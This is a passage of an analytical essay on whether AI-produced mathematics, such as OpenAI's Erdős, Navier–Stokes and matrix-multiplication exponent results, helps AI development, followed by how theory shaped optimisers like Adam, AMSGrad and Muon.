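pairs for some constant C. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could avoid this. The model found arrangements, for infinitely many values of n, with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. This sounds tiny, but it doesn't shrink as the number of points grows, so the conjecture is false.

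Erdős's grid comes from the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems whose richer symmetries allow many more unit distances. Algebraic number theorists knew these systems well but had not expected them to matter for points on a plane. According to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026), Litt called this the first autonomous AI result that was exciting in itself, not merely as a sign of things to come.

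On 1 August, OpenAI published ten more results from an internal version of Astra, its next major model. The problems had seen no progress on the main question for at least a decade. They range from how densely spheres can fill space in high dimensions to how hard it is to find the nearest point of a lattice, a question with links to cryptography. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the tokens needed to find all ten solutions cost roughly $2,000. People then wrote the papers with the model's help, and the model formalised each argument in Lean.

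### "An Alien Mind"

Pachocki's essay of 6 September 2026 is mainly a warning that AI development may soon become too fast to control. He devotes a single sentence to mathematics, writing that OpenAI believes it could make its models better at mathematics research by focusing on it, but "we do not prioritize this direction". The company considers recursive self-improvement and automated alignment research, in which AI systems would work on making AI behave as people intend, more urgent.

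This is hard to reconcile with a strong reading of "definite transfer". If extra work on mathematics improved a model's AI research as much as direct work on AI research did, OpenAI wouldn't have to choose between them. The company evidently expects a better return from working on AI research directly. A weaker reading is still possible, in which early training on mathematics taught the models a great deal about reasoning and further training now teaches them mostly mathematics. Pachocki's reference to improving "specifically mathematics research" fits this reading, but he does not state it explicitly.

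Elsewhere in the essay, Pachocki agrees with much of the critics' case. He calls the study of deep learning "largely an experimental science". OpenAI tries to design principled algorithms and make testable predictions, but its large training runs are experiments, and their results are sometimes surprising. He attributes most long-run progress to greater computing power and sees new algorithms largely as discoveries made along the way. None of this suggests that a lack of better theorems has held OpenAI back.

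The one exception is a theory of generalisation, which would explain how a model will behave in situations unlike those in its training. Pachocki writes that nobody has a satisfactory theory of this kind, and he doubts that people can develop one soon, "at least without the help of more powerful AI". It would be very useful for alignment, because researchers could work out in advance how a model's values would hold up in new situations. An AI mathematician might conceivably help to build it, although Pachocki does not suggest how. A theory about real networks would also need experiments as well as proofs.

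### The largest results came afterwards

Two days after the essay, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. OpenAI's agents proved that a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force can speed up without limit in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once and produced about 130 billion tokens. It finished about 88 hours after the first agents started, and formalising and verifying the proof in Lean took another 17 hours.

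OpenAI had heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and a new model it was training had remarkable scores, so it decided to evaluate the model on all the open Millennium problems. OpenAI no longer prioritised mathematics in training, but it still chose mathematics to test the model.

Although the agents did the mathematics, people also made several decisions that look like research taste. They gave different groups of agents different versions of the question, because nobody knew whether to look for a proof or a disproof. When about 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target and moved agents to it from the other problems. They later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on.

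A dispute about credit followed. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had solved another version of the problem without viscosity. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) presents the dispute as a question of whether researchers can safely use the laboratories' tools for unpublished work. OpenAI acknowledged that the pair had solved their version first and said that neither its staff nor its agents had seen the work before its release. It could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. Even a small leak of this kind would complicate a test of what a model can discover by itself.

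On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reviewed the release four days later in *On mass-produced math*. The model fully solved 63% of the problems, about 234, and settled special cases of another 27%. Complete Lean certificates accompanied 42%, though nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at this level of mathematics.

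The method had become much simpler in a month. One agent working from one prompt produced almost all the results, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that a result took, on average, as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. One of the exceptions to the single-agent, single-prompt method concerns the zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis states that all the nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. Earlier mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a thin, narrowing region.

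### What OpenAI has shown about transfer

OpenAI has published hundreds of proofs but very little evidence that the skill behind them carries over to AI research. It makes its fullest case in the announcement about unit distances, arguing that a model which can keep a complicated argument coherent, connect distant ideas and satisfy expert critics has abilities that are useful in biology, engineering and medicine. It adds that AI will soon take a serious role in the creative parts of research, "most importantly AI research itself". The prediction is reasonable, but the announcement reports no experiment on AI research. Pachocki came slightly closer to offering evidence in his spring interview, when he said that OpenAI's internal models had contributed some minor but impactful ideas, but he didn't say whether training on mathematics had played a part.

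The mathematical results mostly concern how general training affects mathematical ability, rather than the reverse. OpenAI stresses that a general model, which nobody had trained specifically for mathematics, disproved Erdős's conjecture. This is good evidence that general training produces mathematical ability, but it can't show that mathematical training produces general ability, because the model learned from mathematics and other material together. Isolating the effect of the mathematics would take a controlled comparison like those researchers have run on small models, and only a few companies could run one at the scale of Astra.

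There is a better case that the training methods transferred. OpenAI used mathematics to guide the development of its reasoning models, and both Wei and Bubeck describe the resulting methods as general. By spring 2026 the company was using Codex for most of its own programming. Years of work on mathematics problems therefore plausibly contributed to the early steps toward an automated researcher. It is unclear how much, because OpenAI might have developed the same methods on computer code alone. Pachocki would answer that a model's progress is easier to measure in mathematics than in code, since most programming has no single right answer. Easier measurement makes mathematics convenient for developing a method, but not necessary.

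These theorems have so far contributed almost nothing directly to AI development. Leech and colleagues give the practical value of the zeta result as "none". It removes the need for randomness in some algorithms, but the randomised versions are already fast. The results on unit distances and exploding fluids are no more useful for training a network. Ernest Ryu of OpenAI did use ChatGPT on mathematics closer to training, settling a 42-year-old question about Nesterov's method, a classic optimisation algorithm. But OpenAI did not choose its showcase problems for their usefulness to AI research, so their lack of practical value is weak evidence of what its models could do if aimed at that research.

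### Objections to mathematics as a yardstick

OpenAI originally chose mathematics as a way to measure its models. Open problems avoid the difficulty that Epoch AI found with the Olympiad, a shortage of hard problems. But nobody knows how hard an open problem is until someone solves it, and some have stayed open because few people tried. Others are thought to be open but have already been solved. Bubeck once announced on social media that OpenAI's models had found solutions to ten Erdős problems. The Decoder recounts that many readers took this to mean new proofs, but the models had mostly found existing solutions in the literature. They have since produced more than ten new solutions.

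A list of successes also doesn't show how often the model failed. After the August results, Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* criticized it for not disclosing how many. The October release disclosed that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, which means it made some progress on about 9% of them and fully solved about 6%.

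*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, offers a fairer comparison. It fixed a list of 68 open Erdős problems, chosen for interest and difficulty, and gave each of five AI systems $300 per problem to prove or disprove the statement in Lean. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or about two problems. This is consistent with the ten advances, since OpenAI could choose which successes to report. Because the list is fixed, the score can be compared with the next model's. In *About FrontierMath*, Epoch AI addresses another weakness of simple counts by asking mathematicians to sort open problems by significance, so that solving a minor problem doesn't count as much as solving a major one.

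Many mathematicians object to how AI companies use mathematics. In September 2026, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields Medal winners, including Terence Tao, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark, because solving problems is only a proxy for the understanding mathematicians want. Michael Harris of Columbia University had raised a similar worry in June. His *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (2026) describes a fear that the industry's publicity gives people a distorted picture of what mathematics is for. Harris also co-authored the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorses.

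OpenAI's best reply is that some of its results have increased understanding. Thomas Bloom, who helped to explain the unit distance proof, asked whether mathematicians now understood discrete geometry better and answered with "a moderated yes", because the proof showed how much number theory can help with such questions. OpenAI lists five later papers that build on this work, including one that disproves another well-known conjecture, about sums and products. The company has also consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians and promised to pay for workshops on major AI results. These steps may help with the backlog of unread proofs, but they don't address the complaint about treating famous problems as a benchmark, and OpenAI says it is important to keep evaluating its models this way.

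A benchmark could harm mathematics and still measure AI accurately, but the medallists' point about proxies also applies to AI research, where a higher score matters less than knowing why it rose and what to try next. Pachocki writes that current training generally improves easy-to-measure abilities faster than those that are hard to quantify. Mathematics was OpenAI's North Star because it is easy to measure, so by his reasoning its scores will tend to rise faster than the abilities they stand for. In the week of the Navier–Stokes announcement, Fortune (2026) reported that high-level planning was still a minimal share of the research work that OpenAI's staff handed to agents. This hints at such a gap, but the staff may simply have preferred to do the planning themselves, and it is impossible to tell from a mathematics score whether they did.

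## Faster matrix multiplication: a theorem about the main cost of training

One of the results OpenAI released in October 2026 concerns matrix multiplication, which accounts for most of the arithmetic in training a neural network. A network stores its parameters in large matrices, or grids of numbers, and multiplies them by other matrices that represent the text or images it is processing. For each of these multiplications, training needs about two more to work out how the parameters should change. *FalconGEMM* (Zhu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a paper by engineers from Tencent and elsewhere, describes matrix multiplication as dominating the running time of everything from language models to older image networks.

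If any theorem can directly improve how people build AI, it should be one about matrix multiplication. A faster method gives the same answer as the old one, so developers could swap it in without redesigning the model.

### Seven multiplications instead of eight

Here is the ordinary way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices:

```
| a  b |     | e  f |     | ae + bg   af + bh |
| c  d |  ×  | g  h |  =  | ce + dg   cf + dh |
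```

It takes eight multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven:

```
m1 = (a + d)(e + h)        top left     = m1 + m4 − m5 + m7
m2 = (c + d)e              top right    = m3 + m5
m3 = a(f − h)              bottom left  = m2 + m4
m4 = d(g − e)              bottom right = m1 − m2 + m3 + m6
m5 = (a + b)h
m6 = (c − a)(e + f)
m7 = (b − d)(g + h)
```

The top right entry, for example, is af − ah + ah + bh, and the two middle terms cancel.

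Strassen's method doesn't help with single numbers, because it saves one multiplication but needs 18 additions and subtractions instead of four. But the letters can also stand for blocks of a larger matrix. Adding two large blocks takes much less computation than multiplying them, so saving one block multiplication in eight outweighs the extra additions. The same method can then be used to multiply the blocks themselves. A 1,024 × 1,024 matrix can be halved ten times before only single numbers remain, so Strassen's method needs 7¹⁰ multiplications, about 282 million, while the ordinary method needs 8¹⁰, about 1.07 billion. For n × n matrices, the number of multiplications falls from n³ to about n^2.807, where 2.807 is log₂ 7.

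For 4 × 4 matrices the ordinary method takes 64 multiplications. Using Strassen's trick twice takes 7 × 7 = 49.

### From 49 to 48

In 2022 Google DeepMind's AlphaTensor treated the search for such formulas as a single-player game. Each move added one multiplication, and the aim was to reach a correct formula in as few moves as possible. AlphaTensor reduced the number of multiplications for 4 × 4 matrices to 47, but only in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, which is no use for training a network. It also found formulas for ordinary numbers, including one that multiplies a 4 × 4 matrix by a 4 × 5 matrix with 63 multiplications instead of 80. Lifeboat Foundation's *DeepMind breaks 50-year math record using AI* reports that two researchers in Linz, Austria, beat one of the new records by one multiplication within a week.

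DeepMind's next system, AlphaEvolve, uses language models to rewrite computer programs. It runs and scores each new version, then builds on the best ones. In *AlphaEvolve* (May 2025), Novikov, Vũ and colleagues reported a formula that multiplies 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve tried 54 matrix sizes, matched the best known formula for 38 and improved on it for 14.

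Going from 49 multiplications to 48 was a mathematical advance, but its practical value is small because each application saves only about 2% of the multiplications. Neural networks also use real numbers, and one complex multiplication takes at least three real ones, so a formula that relies on complex numbers adds far more multiplications than it saves. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* states that 48 is possible for real numbers too, which would remove this second problem, but the saving would still be about 2%.

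### A faster kernel with the same arithmetic

AlphaEvolve sped up the training of Gemini, Google's main AI model, by improving a kernel, a short program that carries out one operation on a chip. This speedup didn't use the 48-multiplication formula. A large matrix doesn't fit into the chip's fastest memory, so the kernel cuts it into tiles. Tiles that are too small make the chip fetch the same numbers repeatedly, while tiles that are too large may not fit or may leave some of the chip's processors idle.

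Zhu and colleagues give an example of how much the division of work can affect running time. A chip with 78 processors has 1,792 tiles to compute. Assigning the tiles to processors one at a time takes 23 rounds, while assigning them in bundles of seven takes 28, about 22% longer for the same arithmetic.

AlphaEvolve searched for a better way to divide the work in one of Gemini's matrix multiplication kernels. According to Google DeepMind (2025), this made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Those two figures imply roughly how much of the training time the kernel took up. Call its share p. If 23% faster means that the kernel's time is divided by 1.23, then

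1 − p + p/1.23 = 0.99

which gives p ≈ 0.053, or about 5%. (The 1% is a rounded figure, so the true share could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%.) Matrix multiplication as a whole takes much more than that, but a training system spreads it over many kernels.

Saving one per cent of a very expensive training run still saves a lot of money, and this is one of the clearest cases of an AI system improving the training of AI. But no theorem was involved. AlphaEvolve proposed a change, measured how long the kernel took and tried again, which is how critics of the stepping-stone argument would expect useful AI research to look. The kernel and the 48-multiplication formula could both be scored automatically. That favours the idea that methods transfer between mathematics and engineering, although AlphaEvolve could have learned to speed up kernels without working on 4 × 4 matrix multiplication.

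### The exponent

Theorists care less about 4 × 4 matrices than about how the number of operations grows as matrices get larger. They define the exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, as the smallest power of n that some method for multiplying n × n matrices can achieve or come arbitrarily close to. Strassen's method shows that ω is at most 2.807. Proving an upper bound like this usually means describing a method, while proving a lower bound means ruling out every faster method, including those nobody has thought of. It is easy to show that ω is at least 2, because the answer has n² entries.

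Many experts hoped the exponent of matrix multiplication was exactly 2. "I want the exponent to be two because it's beautiful," Chris Umans of the California Institute of Technology told Quanta Magazine (2021).

By 2025 the upper bound on ω was 2.371339. In August 2026 *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) lowered it to 2.371177. AlphaEvolve rewrote the program that searched for the bound, and each version ran for about five hours on a single GPU. The researchers then recomputed the best answer in exact fractions to rule out a rounding error. Even for matrices with a million rows, the improvement lowers the bound on n^ω by only about 0.2%.

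OpenAI then made a much larger jump, first to 2.258 and in October to 9/4, or 2.25.

### How OpenAI reached 9/4

The new method starts from polynomials. Multiplying f₀ + f₁t by a polynomial with four coefficients gives a polynomial with five coefficients. This takes only five multiplications: evaluate both polynomials at five values of t, multiply each pair of values, and work out the coefficients from the five results. (The other steps only add numbers or multiply them by fixed constants, which theorists don't count here.)

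Now choose the four coefficients to be p, εq₀, εq₁ and r, where ε is a tiny number. The five coefficients of the product are:

```
1:    f₀p
t:    f₁p + εf₀q₀
t²:   ε(f₀q₁ + f₁q₀)
t³:   f₀r + εf₁q₁
t⁴:   f₁r
```

The leftover terms in the second and fourth lines are negligible, and dividing the third line by ε leaves f₀q₁ + f₁q₀. One polynomial multiplication therefore gives the products of f₀ and f₁ with p, their products with r, and this sum. It takes five multiplications instead of the usual six. The sum fits into a gap that the other products leave in the middle of the answer.

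This is the smallest case of what *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) calls "tripling". The paper re-proves OpenAI's bound for every number system in which division works, and shows that no combination of these ingredients can bring the bound below 9/4.

OpenAI's original proof established that fast methods exist without constructing one. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a study of the October release, notes that the 13-page argument gives "no competitive finite matrix size". Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, turned it into an explicit algorithm within the month. It packs c + 2 polynomial products into c multiplications, repeats this in many variables at once, and ends up with a rule like Strassen's for a matrix cut into a fixed number of blocks. For a given c, the exponent can get as close as one likes to

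(3/2) · log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

With c = 10 this is 2.367, barely better than the August record. With c = 100 it is 2.261, and it approaches 2.25 only as c grows without limit. Each improvement also requires a more complicated rule with more blocks.

### The proof that nothing does better

On 24 November OpenAI proved that 9/4 is also a lower bound, so the exponent is exactly 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) outlines the 111-page argument. Anyone with a method that beat 9/4 by a fixed margin could use it to keep shrinking a certain kind of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. Eventually the network would be smaller than another theorem allows, so no such method can exist.

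Earlier lower bounds had shown only that the work exceeds a fixed multiple of n², such as 2.5n², which left open the possibility that the exponent was 2. Bill Gasarch, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, writes in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that it had never occurred to him that anyone would prove 2.25 optimal. Aaronson writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he had often heard colleagues express extreme confidence that the exponent was 2, and that he had expected proving any larger value to be nearly as hard as proving P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in computer science.

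OpenAI formalised the exponent in Lean, and Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) rebuilt the proof and passed it through two separate checkers. The paper also gives a bound that the Lean proof doesn't cover. For every n, any method for multiplying n × n matrices needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions, however many additions it uses.

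It is tempting to read this as a limit on how cheap training can get, but it is nowhere near one. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, a realistic size for a language model, the counts are:

| Method or bound | Multiplications |
|---|---|
| Ordinary method | 68.7 billion |
| Strassen's method, applied all the way down | 13.8 billion |
| OpenAI's lower bound | 67 million |

The lower bound would still allow a method with about a thousand times fewer multiplications than the ordinary one. It also applies only to methods that add, subtract, multiply and divide whole numbers or fractions, treating each number as a single unit. Gasarch points out that the question is still open for circuits that work on individual bits, as computer chips do. Training also doesn't need exact products. Many recent chips multiply 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and developers accept the extra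 rounding error when the model still learns.

### Why a better exponent doesn't make training faster

An exponent describes how the work grows with the matrix size n but leaves out the constant factor. Suppose the new method takes C × n^2.25 multiplications. It beats the ordinary n³ only when n is larger than C^(4/3). If C were a million, n would have to exceed 100 million, and storing one such matrix at two bytes per number would take 20 petabytes. Pass doesn't give a value for C but calls the constants "enormous" and the algorithm "galactic", the theorists' term for a method that is faster only on inputs too large to occur in practice.

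The same problem limits an otherwise attractive corollary. Amanov and colleagues show that multiplying an n² × n matrix by an n × n² matrix takes little more than n⁴ operations, so for large enough n it takes hardly more work than writing down the answer. Language models do multiply matrices of this shape. When a model compares every token (a word or part of a word) in a 16,384-token text with every other, and represents each by 128 numbers, n is 128. The ordinary method uses 128 multiplications for each entry of the answer. Eliminating most of them would save a lot of computation, but 128 is far below the sizes at which the theorem starts to help.

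Strassen's method has a small constant, so it is a better guide to what a new formula could do in practice. Its main problem is memory traffic. The chip has to read the blocks, add them together, write the sums to memory and read them back, and moving a number often takes longer than multiplying it. Zhu and colleagues derive a test for when a formula is worth using. For one round of Strassen on square n × n matrices, with their most efficient way of organising the work, it comes down to

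n/26 > (operations per second) / (numbers moved per second)

Nvidia's A100 chip can do about 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and move about 0.8 trillion such numbers per second to or from memory. By this estimate, Strassen helps only when n is above roughly 10,000. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China under US export limits, does fewer than half as many operations per second but moves 2 trillion numbers, so its threshold is only about 1,900. The faster a chip does arithmetic relative to moving data, the less it gains from saving arithmetic, so these methods will become less useful if multiplication speed keeps improving faster than memory speed.

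Rounding is another difficulty. Strassen's formula for the top right entry is a(f − h) + (a + b)h. If a = 1, b = 0, f = 1.23 and h = 1,000, the correct answer is 1.23, but a machine that keeps three significant digits rounds f − h to −999, adds 1,000 and gets 1. The ordinary method, af + bh, gives 1.23. Bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, keeps only two to three significant digits. Chips often add up products at higher precision, but Strassen's method also adds entries before multiplying, and the chip has to round those sums to 16 bits. The polynomial trick with ε is worse, because dividing by a tiny number magnifies any rounding error. Pass avoids this by working with exact whole numbers, but networks aren't trained that way.

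Hardware also limits the gain from a new formula. Modern GPUs have circuits called tensor cores that multiply small tiles in the ordinary way and accept only certain tile sizes, as *Optimal Scheduling Algorithms for LLM Inference* (2025) explains. A new formula can reduce the number of tiles but can't change what happens inside one, and its extra additions have to run on slower general-purpose circuits. There can also be slowdowns that the number of multiplications doesn't predict. When Zhu and colleagues spread Strassen's work more evenly over an H20 GPU, the processors began fetching data from widely separated parts of memory. The chip hit its power limit, its clock slowed from 1.80 to 1.61 gigahertz, and the calculation took longer. They had to reorder the work to benefit from spreading it more evenly.

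### The formulas that do help

Nobody seems to have published a test of the 9/4 method on real hardware since November, and the constants make it unlikely that anyone has tried one. Maier expects the theorem to make no difference to practical computing.

Small formulas have done better. Zhu and colleagues' system, FalconGEMM, takes formulas from AlphaTensor's published code, estimates which would be fastest for the given matrices, and uses the ordinary method when none would help. On 960 combinations of matrix sizes based on three large AI models, it was on average 7.5% to 17.9% faster than the best standard software, depending on the chip and number format. When the team used it to run the models themselves, prompt processing became 11% to 18% faster.

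This is the best evidence so far that mathematical results found by AI can make AI cheaper. AlphaTensor's collection also includes formulas that people found, so we can't credit AI with the whole gain. But in one analysis FalconGEMM ran about 11% faster than Strassen's method alone, and some of that speedup probably came from formulas AlphaTensor discovered. The rest came from engineering. FalconGEMM was 12% to 56% faster than AlphaTensor's own implementation, which was often slower than the ordinary method on smaller matrices.

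The conditions of the GPU tests also favoured the new formulas. One GPU, the H20, has unusually generous memory. The other, the A100, was tested with 32-bit numbers, which it multiplies much more slowly than the 16-bit numbers common in training. If similar gains did carry over to training, they could easily exceed the 1% from AlphaEvolve's kernel. For example, if matrix multiplication took 70% of the training time and became 10% faster, the whole run would take about 6% less time. However, Zhu and colleagues measured only finished models. Training repeats its calculations over many thousands of steps, and each step starts from parameters that already contain the rounding errors of the steps before.

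## Adam, Muon and μP: what theory has given to training methods

Faster matrix multiplication would speed up each training step but leave the optimiser, the rule for updating a model's parameters after each batch of data, unchanged. Mathematicians were proving theorems about optimisation long before anyone trained a large network, so theory has had a long time to contribute to training methods.

### How Adam works

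The loss is a single number that measures a model's errors during training. A parameter's gradient is how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. Plain gradient descent multiplies each gradient by a fixed learning rate and subtracts the result from the parameter. This works badly when some gradients are a thousand times larger than others, because no single learning rate suits them all.

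Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced in a paper of 2015, adjusts the step for each parameter separately. It keeps a running average of the gradient g and another of its square:

```
m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g
v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²
x ← x − α · m / (√v + ε)
```

Here x is the parameter, α is the learning rate, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v, the typical size of recent gradients, gives every parameter steps of a similar size. β₁ and β₂ set roughly how many recent batches the averages reflect. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, so v mostly reflected the last 20 or so batches.

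Heilman and Mohanty (2026), in *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited*, put the Adam paper's citations at nearly 250,000. DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 2 were trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam that also shrinks the parameters slightly at every step.

### The flaw in the proof

Kingma and Ba's paper on Adam included a proof that it converges, meaning that its average loss eventually approaches that of the best fixed choice of parameters. The proof was wrong. *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019) traced the error to an assumption that the effective learning rate, α/√v, never increases. It can increase because v, the running average of squared gradients, falls as the effect of a large gradient fades.

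The counterexample has a single parameter x, which must stay between −1 and 1. The slope of the loss is C on every third step and −1 on the other two, where C is any number above 2. With C = 3, the slopes add up to 1 over three steps, so the total loss is lowest at x = −1 and highest at x = 1. Gradient descent moves x by −3, +1 and +1 times the learning rate over those steps, so x eventually reaches −1.

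For Adam, Reddi and colleagues set β₁ to 0, so that m is just the current gradient, and β₂ to 1/(1 + C²), which is 0.1 here. After a few rounds v settles into a cycle:

| Slope | v | Adam's move, in multiples of α |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.21 | −1.05 |
| −1 | 1.72 | +0.76 |
| −1 | 1.07 | +0.97 |

The moves add up to +0.68, so x drifts to +1. The large slope raises v on the same step, so Adam divides that slope by almost 3. v has mostly fallen back by the time the small slopes arrive, so Adam shrinks them much less.

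Nobody trains a language model with β₂ = 0.1, but Reddi and colleagues also proved that a bad example exists for any β₁ smaller than √β₂, which includes GPT-3's settings. They ran a simulation with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99, where the slope was 1,010 once every 101 steps and −10 the rest of the time, and Adam again ended up at +1. In July 2026 Heilman and Mohanty extended the result to all values of β₁ and β₂. They showed that for any β₁ and β₂, slopes of 2 + δ, −1 and −1 send Adam in the wrong direction if δ is small enough. AdamW and Muon also fail on this example.

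### Why the error did so little harm

Reddi and colleagues proposed a fix, AMSGrad, which divides by the square root of the largest v so far instead of the current one. In the example above, this keeps v at about 8.2, so the moves become −1.05, +0.35 and +0.35, and x moves toward −1 as it should. Models trained with AMSGrad also recognised handwritten digits and small images better than those trained with Adam. The paper won one of three best-paper awards at a leading machine learning conference in 2018, according to the review *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022).

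Developers mostly kept using Adam, including for Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3, which appeared years after AMSGrad. Heilman and Mohanty find that Adam still seems to be more widely used than AMSGrad, despite Adam's weaker guarantees. Theorists, however, have widely used AMSGrad to study why methods like Adam work, as *Non-asymptotic Convergence of Adam-type Reinforcement Learning Algorithms under Markovian Sampling* (2020) notes. AMSGrad's convergence proof was also faulty, and Tran and Le found the mistake and supplied a new proof in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version* (2019).

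Part of the explanation is that the theorem applies when Adam's settings are fixed first and the problem is then chosen to make them fail, whereas a developer starts with a problem and looks for settings that work on it. Heilman and Mohanty cite research showing that, once the problem is fixed, β₁ and β₂ can be chosen so that Adam converges.

The damage can also be tiny. According to Heilman and Mohanty's formulas, Adam with GPT-3's settings drifts in the wrong direction only while δ is below about 0.0027. It then goes to the wrong end of the interval, but that end is worse by less than 0.002 per step. The damage is greater in the examples with rare, very large slopes, and Reddi and colleagues thought the same effect might realistically at least slow some training down. However, the developers of GPT-3 and Llama 2 capped unusually large gradients, which suggests that they worried more about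 the harm these gradients could do than about losing the information in them.

Developers have gone against the theory's practical advice. The counterexample is a reason to prefer a large β₂, which makes v change slowly, and the usual recommendation was 0.999. Google used that value for its language model BERT, but GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 all used 0.95.

AI can now formalise published proofs, which is revealing more errors of this kind. *ProofLoom* (Wang, Li and Yuan, 2026) reports 28 discrepancies in published work on optimisation. If they are like the error in Adam's convergence proof, most will seriously affect the theorems but have very little effect on how people train models.

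### Muon

Adam treats a weight matrix as a long list of separate numbers. Muon, which Keller Jordan and collaborators introduced in 2024, makes use of the fact that it is a matrix. Any matrix acts along a set of independent directions, with a strength for each one, its singular value. In a typical update a few directions are much stronger than the rest. Muon keeps the directions but makes all the strengths roughly equal to one. In a simple case:

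```
| 0.5   0    |        | 1  0 |
| 0     0.01 |   →    | 0  1 |
```

If the running average of the gradient is M = UΣVᵀ, where the diagonal matrix Σ holds the strengths, Muon replaces M with an approximation of UVᵀ. Mathematicians call UVᵀ orthogonal, or semi-orthogonal if it isn't square.

Computing UVᵀ exactly is slow on a GPU. Muon approximates it with a few Newton–Schulz steps, which need only matrix multiplications and additions. It first scales the matrix so that no strength exceeds 1, and then repeats

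```
X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X
```

Each step turns a strength s into as + bs³ + cs⁵ and leaves the directions unchanged. With the textbook coefficients, 15/8, −10/8 and 3/8, every strength eventually reaches 1, but weak ones take many steps. Five steps raise 0.01 only to 0.23. Jordan's coefficients, 3.4445, −4.7750 and 2.0315, raise it to 0.70 in five steps, but the strengths never settle at 1. One that starts at 0.5, for example, is at 0.77 after five steps.

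*The Polar Express* (Amsel, Persson and colleagues, 2025) describes how Jordan found these coefficients by a heuristic numerical search rather than deriving them from a theorem. Muon proved effective in a training speedrun, a public contest to train a model to a fixed quality in the least time. PyTorch, the software library that many AI researchers use, now includes a version of Muon that uses Jordan's coefficients by default.

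Theory contributed to the design of Muon itself. Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse had asked which change to a weight matrix reduces the loss fastest, given a limit on how much the change can stretch any input. For a small change, the answer is a multiple of −UVᵀ, which is Muon's update. This derivation may not explain why Muon works. *Muon is Not That Special* (2026) tested a version that gives the directions random strengths instead of equal ones, and that version performed just as well. If this result holds for large models, the theory led to a good method without correctly explaining why it works.

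### What Polar Express improved

Amsel and colleagues used mathematics instead of trial and error to look for better coefficients. Their method, Polar Express, uses a different a, b and c at each step, so five steps involve 15 coefficients, which would be awkward to optimise together. Polar Express instead chooses the best three for the first step, works out what range of strengths can remain, chooses the best three for that range, and so on. They proved that no other sequence of the same length and form has a smaller worst-case error.

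They then trained versions of GPT-2, an old OpenAI language model, to see whether this helped. Lower is better:

| Model and training data | AdamW | Muon, Jordan's coefficients | Muon, Polar Express |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124M parameters, 1 billion tokens | 4.197 | 3.639 | 3.588 |
| 774M parameters, 1 billion tokens | not given | 3.398 | 3.340 |
| 774M parameters, 10 billion tokens | not given | 2.921 | 2.913 |

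Polar Express improves on Jordan's version and takes no more compute to run, and the speedrun has adopted it. The gain is small, though, compared with the gain from Muon itself, which came out of trial and error. On the smallest model, switching from AdamW to Muon lowered the loss by 0.558, and the optimal coefficients, which come from the theorem, lowered it by another 0.051, about one eleventh as much. On the larger model, the gain from these coefficients shrank from 0.058 to 0.008 with ten times the data.

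Amsel and colleagues also tried computing UVᵀ exactly, which doubled the time of each training step and didn't lower the final loss. Two or three steps of Polar Express were too few, five or six were enough, and more accuracy didn't help. The theorem shows how to get the smallest error from a given number of steps, but they had to find out by experiment how small the error needs to be.

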